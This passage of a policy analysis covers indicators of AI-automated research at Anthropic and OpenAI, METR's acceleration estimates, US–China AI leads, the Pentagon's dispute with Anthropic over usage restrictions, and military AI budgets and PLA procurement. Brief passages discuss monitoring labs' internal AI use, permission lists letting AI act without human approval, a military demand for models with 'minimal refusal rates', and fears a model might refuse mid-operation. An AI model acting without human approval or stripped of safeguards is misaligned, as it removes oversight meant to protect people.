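| Headcount and performance | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | Developers; outsiders partly, from sites such as LinkedIn | Moderate to high |
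| Uses of compute | The company's own AI agents take more compute relative to customers | Developers; outsiders roughly, from spending | High |
| Capital share | Compute takes more of the research budget | Developers, reporting to governments in confidence | Moderate |
| Permission lists | AI may take major actions without human approval | Developers | Moderate to high |

The capital share is the cost of compute for research divided by all research spending. A developer that spends $3 billion on research compute and $1 billion on salaries and everything else has a capital share of 75 percent. If it doubles its compute spending, the share rises to 86 percent. The extra money may go to AI agents that do researchers' work, but it may just as well go to a bigger training run or more expensive chips. A breakdown of compute use would help distinguish these explanations by showing how much went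 to the company's own agents.

Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how researchers spend their time with software that classifies what is on each person's screen. A shift from writing and debugging code to instructing AI systems and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss work done away from the screen, such as solving a problem on a walk. How people spend their time could also shift because managers changed the company's priorities.

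Headcount is a harder indicator to interpret. A company that automates research may eventually need fewer people, but until then AI lets each employee achieve more, so the company may hire more people. An analyst who waits for layoffs could therefore miss most of the progress toward automation.

Most of these metrics are lagging indicators of automation, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, because they record what has already happened inside a company. AI systems' scores on research tasks are available earlier, but nobody can use them to estimate precisely how AI affects real research.

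### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The term comes from an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

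To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how far AI was involved in each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels of involvement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

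The jump from 1 to 26 percent probably makes the change look more abrupt than it was. The index counts tasks that have crossed a threshold, so a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks from just below AL4 to just above it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic passed that mark some time ago if "collaborates" counts as substantial automation, but is only about halfway there if only "leads" counts. Epoch AI's list of the tasks in AI research could give laboratories a common vocabulary, which would at least make their estimates of automation comparable.

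In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning itself by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI's definition is based on task difficulty and Anthropic's on the share of all work, so their announcements don't show which company has automated more.

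### Evidence of acceleration

A company can automate a lot of work without improving its models any faster. Anthropic therefore set a threshold for speed in its safety policy, which is compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" (quoted by Chan and colleagues). In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than twofold.

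The confidential version of the same document was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still called a factor above two plausible. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the confidential version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

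According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had much thinner evidence in February, when it judged the risk very low mainly because of a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) replied that such a survey provided little evidence and that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including test scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

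The twofold estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The 1.4 figure is relevant to comparing countries because one company's speedup may not extend to its whole industry.

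METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it but stresses that this is very uncertain. That estimate implies that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI. In informal polls, employees gave far higher estimates of AI's effect, saying that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a more productive employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

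The amount of code a company writes is a poor guide to the speed of its research for a similar reason. Thomas Kwa has modelled how much faster research must be if Anthropic's code output has grown eightfold, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusions. A reader of his article considered the extreme case in which coding takes half of researchers' time and every result needs a fixed amount of other work. Researchers could then produce only twice as much useful code, even if coding became instantaneous. An eightfold increase would mean that researchers can replace some of the other work with code, or that much of the new code adds little.

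METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index could instead prove too low if automation spreads to more research tasks. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the study and has little confidence in the finding.

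The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks. Based on the published evidence, some acceleration at Anthropic is likely, but a doubling is a best guess.

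### What a short lead is worth

Suppose that American developers suddenly start improving their models three times as fast, the top of METR's range, while Chinese developers continue at the old pace. The table counts progress in months of work at the old pace, and the Americans start 6.5 months ahead.

| Months since the change | American level | Chinese level | Lead in old-pace months | Lead by the calendar |
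|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 26 | 6.5 | 19.5 | 6.5 |
| 12 | 42.5 | 12 | 30.5 | 10.2 |

The calendar lead is the time since American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. It is unchanged 6.5 months after American developers triple their pace, because Chinese models have only just reached the level at which the Americans sped up. But the Americans are now ahead by 19.5 months of progress at the old pace. If Chinese developers also triple their pace at this point, the calendar lead stays at 6.5 months and still represents 19.5 months of old-pace progress. If they do not, the calendar lead begins to widen, but after a year it is still only a third of the lead in old-pace months.

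The number of months China is behind is a late indicator of an acceleration. Comparing both sides' best scores on the same day would reveal it sooner if the best models were public, but often they are not. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and METR's estimate of 1.9 exceeds an earlier company figure of 1.7 because it includes such models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that nothing had changed apart from a single jump.

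Even 19.5 months of progress may have little effect on a contest between fleets, because a new submarine, aircraft or missile usually takes years to design, test and build. If two navies each need eight years to turn the same AI-assisted discovery into a working sonar network, the navy that starts 6.5 months earlier finishes 6.5 months earlier. Faster AI could shorten the design work for both, but much of the timetable would still depend on shipyards and sea trials.

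A short lead is more useful where the product is software and the armed forces already have everything else they need. Cyber operations are the obvious example. A state with the better model could search its rival's networks for weaknesses that the rival cannot yet find, and install hidden access that keeps working after the rival's models catch up. An intelligence agency could work through years of stored intercepts in a few weeks and keep what it learned. An army could send better target-recognition software to drones it already owns, although it would have to test the software first.

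Security checks and integration use up part of a country's lead in AI development. If the lead is 6.5 months and an agency takes four months to get a new model onto its classified networks, it has 2.5 months before its rival's developers have something equivalent. If it takes seven, the rival's developers will have an equivalent model before the agency can use its own, although the rival's agencies may be just as slow. A country whose developers stay ahead can keep its advantage, but only if its agencies adopt new models as fast as the developers produce them.

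### What each side can see

Public benchmarks track AI progress, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies. The best evidence comes from American developers, who mostly report on themselves, and Chinese developers publish little that is comparable. Officials in Beijing can read that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research, but officials in Washington have no such figure for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

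Even the American figures need careful interpretation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to evaluate it, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. Chan and colleagues point out that a company that fears government intervention may instead understate how much it has automated. Outside evaluators can correct for both biases, but METR's study covers only one company.

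For Chinese developers, analysts must rely on indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues consider far less reliable than monitoring inside the laboratories. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examines several such signs for the industry as a whole. An acceleration in benchmark results would be the clearest sign, though a single impressive model may only reflect an unusually large training run. Rising compute prices would be consistent with algorithms improving faster than the chip supply grows, but chips are rented across borders, so a price rise would not show whose algorithms had improved.

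Compute efficiency looks like a more promising indicator for China, because some Chinese developers have disclosed enough to estimate the training compute of their models. If successive models reached the same scores with much less compute each time, automated research could be the reason, but so could distillation from American models or better data. If a Chinese developer automated its research but kept its best models in-house, outsiders would have very little to measure until it released one.

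## Ties between AI developers and the state

Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so armed forces that want the best ones usually need an arrangement with a developer. Analysts watch these arrangements for signs that a state is preparing to use its best models militarily. The ties can be ranked in five steps of increasing state control, though a government can skip steps.

| Step | What outsiders would see | What it suggests about military intent |
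|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | Contract notices, price lists, chatbot accounts for staff | Very little, since civilian ministries buy the same products |
| Deployment on classified networks | Official announcements, security approvals, job advertisements for cleared engineers | The armed forces want AI for intelligence and operations as well as office work |
| Staff clearances and state security at laboratories | Facility clearances, officials on site, guards, limits on foreign staff | The state considers the models or methods worth stealing |
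| Legal compulsion or priority access | Legal orders, lawsuits, agencies using a model before customers do | The state wants a particular capability soon, or wants to keep it from others |
| Direct state direction | Officials setting research goals, staff and chips moving to state projects | A national project, probably a military one if defence officials run it |

### The United States

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began with ordinary purchases from AI developers. In July 2025, it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). By May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used its AI portal, GenAI.mil, according to the department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. That total includes anyone who tried the portal, so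 it is a poor measure of use in combat.

The same announcement said that eight companies would run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several mainly supply chips or cloud computing, so the Pentagon gained fewer than eight frontier models. But the use of AI on classified networks is a better sign of military intent than the portal, because armed forces keep their intelligence and war plans on those networks. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

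The terms of these contracts are harder to find. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records about four developers that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Biddle's companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This demand could point to use in combat, because commercial models often refuse requests about weapons. It could also reflect medical needs, since in 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency.

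Security clearances take longer to arrange than purchases. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Applications for clearance would therefore be a good leading indicator if outsiders could see them.

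Staff also move between government and the developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense leads OpenAI's national security initiatives. It also mentions voluntary testing of AI models by the National Security Agency (NSA) under an executive order of June 2026. Both ties are some way short of state-imposed security at a laboratory, which would mean government guards, background checks on researchers or a ban on hiring foreigners.

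### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

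On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The first threat implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential, so Hegseth was probably more interested in winning the negotiation than in any risk of sabotage.

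After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth told defence contractors to end all business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote in an email to Amodei, "we are very close here".

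Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second statute covers "any person", whether hostile or not.

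According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery.

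Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*), even though the California court has permanently blocked the designation under the other statute.

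The two restrictions may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts also prohibit mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". Without the full contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI obtained a real limit or only different wording.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests that state pressure on AI developers is a poor measure of military strength. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but the Pentagon then spent months moving classified work to other models, so the government probably had weaker AI for a time even though it had taken a harsher approach.

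Other officials were meanwhile working more closely with Anthropic. The company briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before anyone outside the company could use it. In April, according to press reports in the court's file, the NSA, a Pentagon agency that spies on foreign networks, began deploying the model. Anthropic offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, but a model that finds software weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers. This was perhaps the year's most important tie for anyone worried about a sudden cyber advantage, yet it would not have appeared on a list of the Pentagon's AI contractors.

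### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Its commitments resemble safety regulation but have no legal force, and none gives the armed forces access to a model.

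Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. It is a coordinating task force, although he had earlier said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the other leaders are Michael from the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the federal personnel office. The force will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

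Two of the four leaders of the "Super Intelligence Force" come from defence and intelligence, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". But the group's stated duties are mostly civilian. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it will review how the government learns of AI breaches and recommend better responses under existing powers. Its first report is due within 120 days, by early February 2027. If the report proposes giving intelligence agencies new models before the public, the United States would be moving towards formal priority access. If it proposes a government laboratory with its own chips and security-cleared researchers, that would mean direct state direction of AI development.

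### China

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, money and skilled people between its civilian economy and its armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired a commission to oversee it since 2017. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and the mobilisation law allows the state to requisition their property. A Chinese developer ordered to help the PLA could hardly refuse in public, let alone sue.

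These laws are nearly useless as a warning because they are in force whether or not Beijing is preparing anything. American presidents have likewise had the Defense Production Act since 1950. An analyst needs evidence that officials are using the laws. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai, 2021) argued that Americans often mistook the strategy's ambitions for its results. The PLA's purchase notices show that it buys from private AI companies, but a voluntary sale is an ordinary purchase, in China as elsewhere, and is not evidence that officials are using these laws.

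A military's use of a company's AI models does not necessarily show that the company is cooperating with it. In June 2025 Reuters quoted a senior American official as saying that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records for the PLA and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so any PLA unit can download a model without contacting the company. Reuters had reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the PLA built a military chatbot on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, but this was not taken as proof that Meta was working for Beijing.

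PLA use of an open model is evidence of adoption but does little to establish a tie with the developer. Signs of a tie would be DeepSeek engineers adapting a model for a military unit, or the PLA running a version unavailable to anyone else.

The Pentagon's listing of a company as a Chinese military company does not establish that it has sold weapons to the PLA. Under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, the Pentagon can list a company as a contributor to military-civil fusion for other reasons, such as receiving certain government research support. Tencent has been on the list since January 2025. Later that year the Pentagon told Congress that Alibaba and Baidu belonged on it too. In February 2026 it posted a new list with both names but withdrew it the same day, so neither company was on the list in force at the time. The Pentagon must update the list every year and publishes it in the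 Federal Register, where analysts can check a company's current status.

The listings of Alibaba and Baidu changed twice in one day, although any work the companies do for the PLA did not. Because the listings depend on American trade policy and diplomacy as well as on Chinese behaviour, a change in them does not necessarily indicate a change in a company's ties to the PLA.

Limits on people's travel are more interesting because they burden China's own companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These measures resemble the third step, in which the state protects a laboratory's knowledge as a secret, but they could also reflect a fear of losing the best engineers to American employers.

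State ownership is weaker evidence of military intent. State-backed funds hold "golden shares" of about 1 percent in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and these shares can carry a board seat. The subsidiaries deal with news, video and other media, so the purpose is more likely censorship than military control.

Comparing the United States and China on these steps is hard because much more information is public in the United States. Much of the best evidence on American ties came from lawsuits. If China's ties look looser, the reason may be that nobody has been able to publish the evidence of them.

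### Other reasons for closer ties

A government that wants its AI industry to grow will sign contracts with developers, help them get chips and block foreign takeovers, just as one preparing for war would. But a government seeking growth would also be expected to support companies with no military products, whereas one preparing for war would favour the few with the capabilities it needs. Safety regulation also brings officials into laboratories, but regulators normally test every developer against the same standard, so secret tests of a single company's cyber model would look more like military preparation.

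AI developers initiate many of their ties with the state. In October 2026 Anthropic offered government bodies a 40 percent discount, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The company says weekly use of its government product has grown about eightfold since February, when Trump ordered agencies to drop it. This growth does not by itself indicate a mobilisation, because the agreement covers town councils as well as federal agencies.

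Contract announcements are weak evidence partly because they usually help the company attract other customers and make the ministry look modern, so both want them. Rivals also read them. *Drawing the Line* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, discussed the Pentagon's May agreements within six weeks.

### When researchers go quiet

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through American and British journals for work on nuclear fission and found that it had almost disappeared. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. American physicists had begun holding back their papers in 1940, two years before the Manhattan Project started, so the drop in publications was a leading indicator of the project.

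When an AI developer stops publishing research or ends public access to its systems, that can be more informative than an announcement. Researchers want credit for their results, and developers recruit staff through publications and earn money from public access, so they give these up only for a strong reason.

A sudden halt in developers' publishing can be stronger evidence of a coming AI-based military breakthrough than new state contracts, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a state is preparing such a breakthrough. If the state would announce new contracts with developers 90 percent of the time when preparing one and 60 percent of the time when not, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and an announcement raises the estimate to about 7 percent. If several developers would suddenly stop publishing on one subject in 30 percent of cases with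 a preparation under way and 3 percent without, the ratio is 10, and a halt raises the estimate from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

The 3 percent figure may be too low. If developers often withhold information for commercial reasons, it could easily be 15 percent, and the ratio would fall to 2. Competition partly explains why OpenAI withheld technical details of GPT-4, and developers now restrict some cyber capabilities to prevent misuse. One company's silence is therefore weak evidence. It would be more worrying if rival companies and universities all stopped publishing on a subject such as submarine detection within a few months and the specialists also stopped attending conferences, although secrecy can also be a bluff.

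Continued publication is only weak evidence that a state is not preparing a breakthrough. On the original numbers, 70 percent of states preparing one would keep publishing as usual, so a normal flow of papers lowers the analyst's estimate only from 5 percent to a little under 4 percent.

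## Budgets and contracts for AI-enabled systems

Armed forces usually pay for AI-enabled weapons and software before they use them, and much of this spending leaves a public record. The record is better evidence of military intent than a country's stock of chips, because it shows what the armed forces want. It is also easy to misread, since news reports may describe budget requests and signed contracts similarly.

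### From request to sustainment

Military money passes through six stages. The delays below are rough American norms, and large programmes often take much longer.

| Stage | What it proves | Usual wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Officials want something and have estimated its cost | Eight months to a year |
| Appropriation | The legislature has agreed to pay | Weeks to two years |
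| Solicitation | A particular office is looking for a supplier | A few months to more than a year |
| Award | A company has a contract, perhaps only for a prototype | Months for software and small drones, years for aircraft and ships |
| Delivery | The armed forces have the equipment | Months to years |
| Sustainment | The state is paying to keep the equipment in use | |

A contract award can be weak evidence of actual spending or delivery. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with four AI developers had a ceiling of $200 million each, and the Pentagon could spend far less. Delivery can also lag far behind the award. The US Navy chose Boeing in 2018 to build the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker aircraft, and the Pentagon was still presenting it as an advanced system in its April 2026 budget briefing.

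The United States publishes detailed budget requests and appropriations. China publishes little about either, so outsiders often first learn of a PLA project when a unit advertises for suppliers.

### The American request for 2027

The Department of War asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. That is 44 percent more than the year before. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect commanders, sensors and weapons, including $46 billion for computing infrastructure. It lists another $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems".

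Most of the second sum belongs to Drone Dominance, a plan to buy drones in very large numbers. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the plan's $53.6 billion as follows:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones
- $13.5 billion for a logistics network to supply drones in a war
- $4.5 billion for software that lets them work together
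- $4.3 billion for training, exercises, integration and sustainment

The $54.0 billion and $53.6 billion figures overlap by only $39.2 billion, because the first includes other drone programmes and leaves out the defences counted in the second.

The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the office that would run the plan, would rise 240-fold, from $225.9 million to nearly $54 billion, but the true increase in funding for autonomous systems is probably closer to fourfold. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", many of which other offices used to fund, and a year earlier the Pentagon had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across all its offices. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calls the rise in DAWG's budget apparently the largest one-year increase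 for any defence programme or office. DAWG would have five years to spend the money, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Proposed Budget Provides $54 Billion to Drone Development* (2026).

Congress had not enacted any of this funding by early December 2026. The administration put all the money for Drone Dominance and the $46 billion for computing into a separate $350 billion bill, which it hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that this bill appears unable to advance. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* summarises the Republican draft of the regular defence bill, which would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG.

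The US government is running on a stopgap law that mostly keeps spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Stopgap laws normally forbid new programmes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) warns of a greater risk that the Pentagon will spend the whole year under such a law. By November, the April request was a very misleading measure of American drone strength.

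Some smaller programmes are further along. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Drone Dominance began in December 2025 with $1 billion to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or just under $3,000 each. The Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics in 2024 to build the first collaborative combat aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The 2027 request also includes three medium uncrewed ships.

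### What the PLA asks companies to build

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI purchases comes from solicitations. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected these from a larger set of procurement documents using keywords and an OpenAI language model, which classified each document as AI-related or not. The model also translated the requests into English, and the researchers checked some of its work.

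They then read a large subset themselves and selected requests about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They mostly set aside robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies. They sorted the requests by task and by domain, such as sea or space, but did not count the requests in each group, because many covered several tasks and others were too vague.

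Many requests concerned areas of American strength. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, and maps of ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which help to show when something in the water is out of place. It also sought algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation. One command system was to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

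Other requests concerned deception and espionage. One was for a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Another was for a tool to test encryption methods, probably including one that Japan's government used until 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

Most of the budgets were small, and many requests required a finished product within three to six months of signing. The study interprets this as the PLA experimenting with many cheap projects and expecting some to fail. Short schedules could help the PLA learn quickly, but many requests also excluded the newest companies by requiring bidders to have been in business for at least three years.

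The sample leaves out classified purchases, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons. It therefore favours cheap projects that commercial companies can do, which is probably why the PLA advertised them. It also includes some projects that may not involve AI, because the researchers counted anything that might support it, such as data collection. They admit that "algorithm" in some of the space requests may mean ordinary orbital mechanics. Outsiders cannot easily check these judgements because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

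The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants to use AI to find American submarines, but they don't show whether any supplier succeeded. Later orders would be better evidence of success. For example, if a naval unit bought a sonar program for one ship in 2024, then ordered it for forty ships and hired a company to maintain it, the program probably worked.

### AI-native systems and relabelled ones

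Neither American budget lines nor the CSET study's selection rule isolates AI-native systems, meaning those designed around AI from the start. The Pentagon's $54.0 billion includes drones that soldiers steer by radio, and Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that technology for operating drones with little or no human help still falls short of its promise.

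One practical test is what a system could do without its AI. A helicopter would still fly without software that predicts when its parts will fail. A radio-controlled drone that uses AI to stay on target when the enemy jams its signal would still fly but miss more often. A swarm whose drones divide up targets among themselves could not do its job. By this test, the $4.5 billion for software that lets drones work together is the part of Drone Dominance closest to AI-native spending. Much of the $6.8 billion that the Pentagon wants for integrating AI into "platforms, systems, and workflows" would add AI to existing equipment or office work.

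AI-native systems are not always the ones a rival should fear most, since better software can reach weapons an army already owns much sooner.

### Is AI 1 percent of the defence budget?

In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre disputed the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. According to the published summary, his reason was that AI makes up roughly 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget, but the summary does not explain how that figure was calculated. The 2027 budget request shows how much AI's share depends on what is counted as AI spending.

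| What counts as AI | Billion dollars | Share of the 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, AI integration, and two targeting and command systems | 11.3 | 0.8% |
| The whole line for AI and command networks | 58.5 | 4.0% |
| That line plus autonomous and remotely operated systems | 112.5 | 7.8% |

Scharre's estimate fits the narrowest definition. It could also fit a somewhat broader one if reconciliation fails. Without the $46 billion for computing, the budget line for AI and command networks would be at most 1.1 percent of the remaining $1.1 trillion.

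A small share supports Scharre's view that the two countries are competing mainly over how well they adopt AI, but AI could still have a large military effect because software is cheap to copy. Suppose an air force has 20,000 missiles that hit half the time, and spends $50 million on software that raises the hit rate to three-quarters. It can then expect 5,000 more hits. Getting those hits with the old software would take another 10,000 missiles, which would cost $10 billion at $1 million each, yet the AI budget would show only the $50 million spent on software.

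### Why national totals compare badly

Comparing American and Chinese spending is harder still, because converting a whole budget at one exchange rate hides differences in wages and prices. Engineers generally earn less in China, so the same amount of money pays for more work there, but smuggled American chips may cost more there than they would in the United States.

Secrecy adds a larger error to estimates of China's spending. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that China's real defence spending was between $330 billion and $450 billion, 40 to 90 percent above the announced budget. If AI's share were between 1 and 4 percent, China's military AI spending would be between $3.3 billion and $18 billion. That range is too wide to tell whether China spends more or less than the United States on a comparable set of projects.

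Military budgets can miss capabilities that come from civilian products. A PLA unit can download a DeepSeek model for free, while the Pentagon may pay a company for something similar. Governments can also move spending between categories. The American budget request counts datacentres as AI, but another country could record the same buildings as construction or telecommunications.

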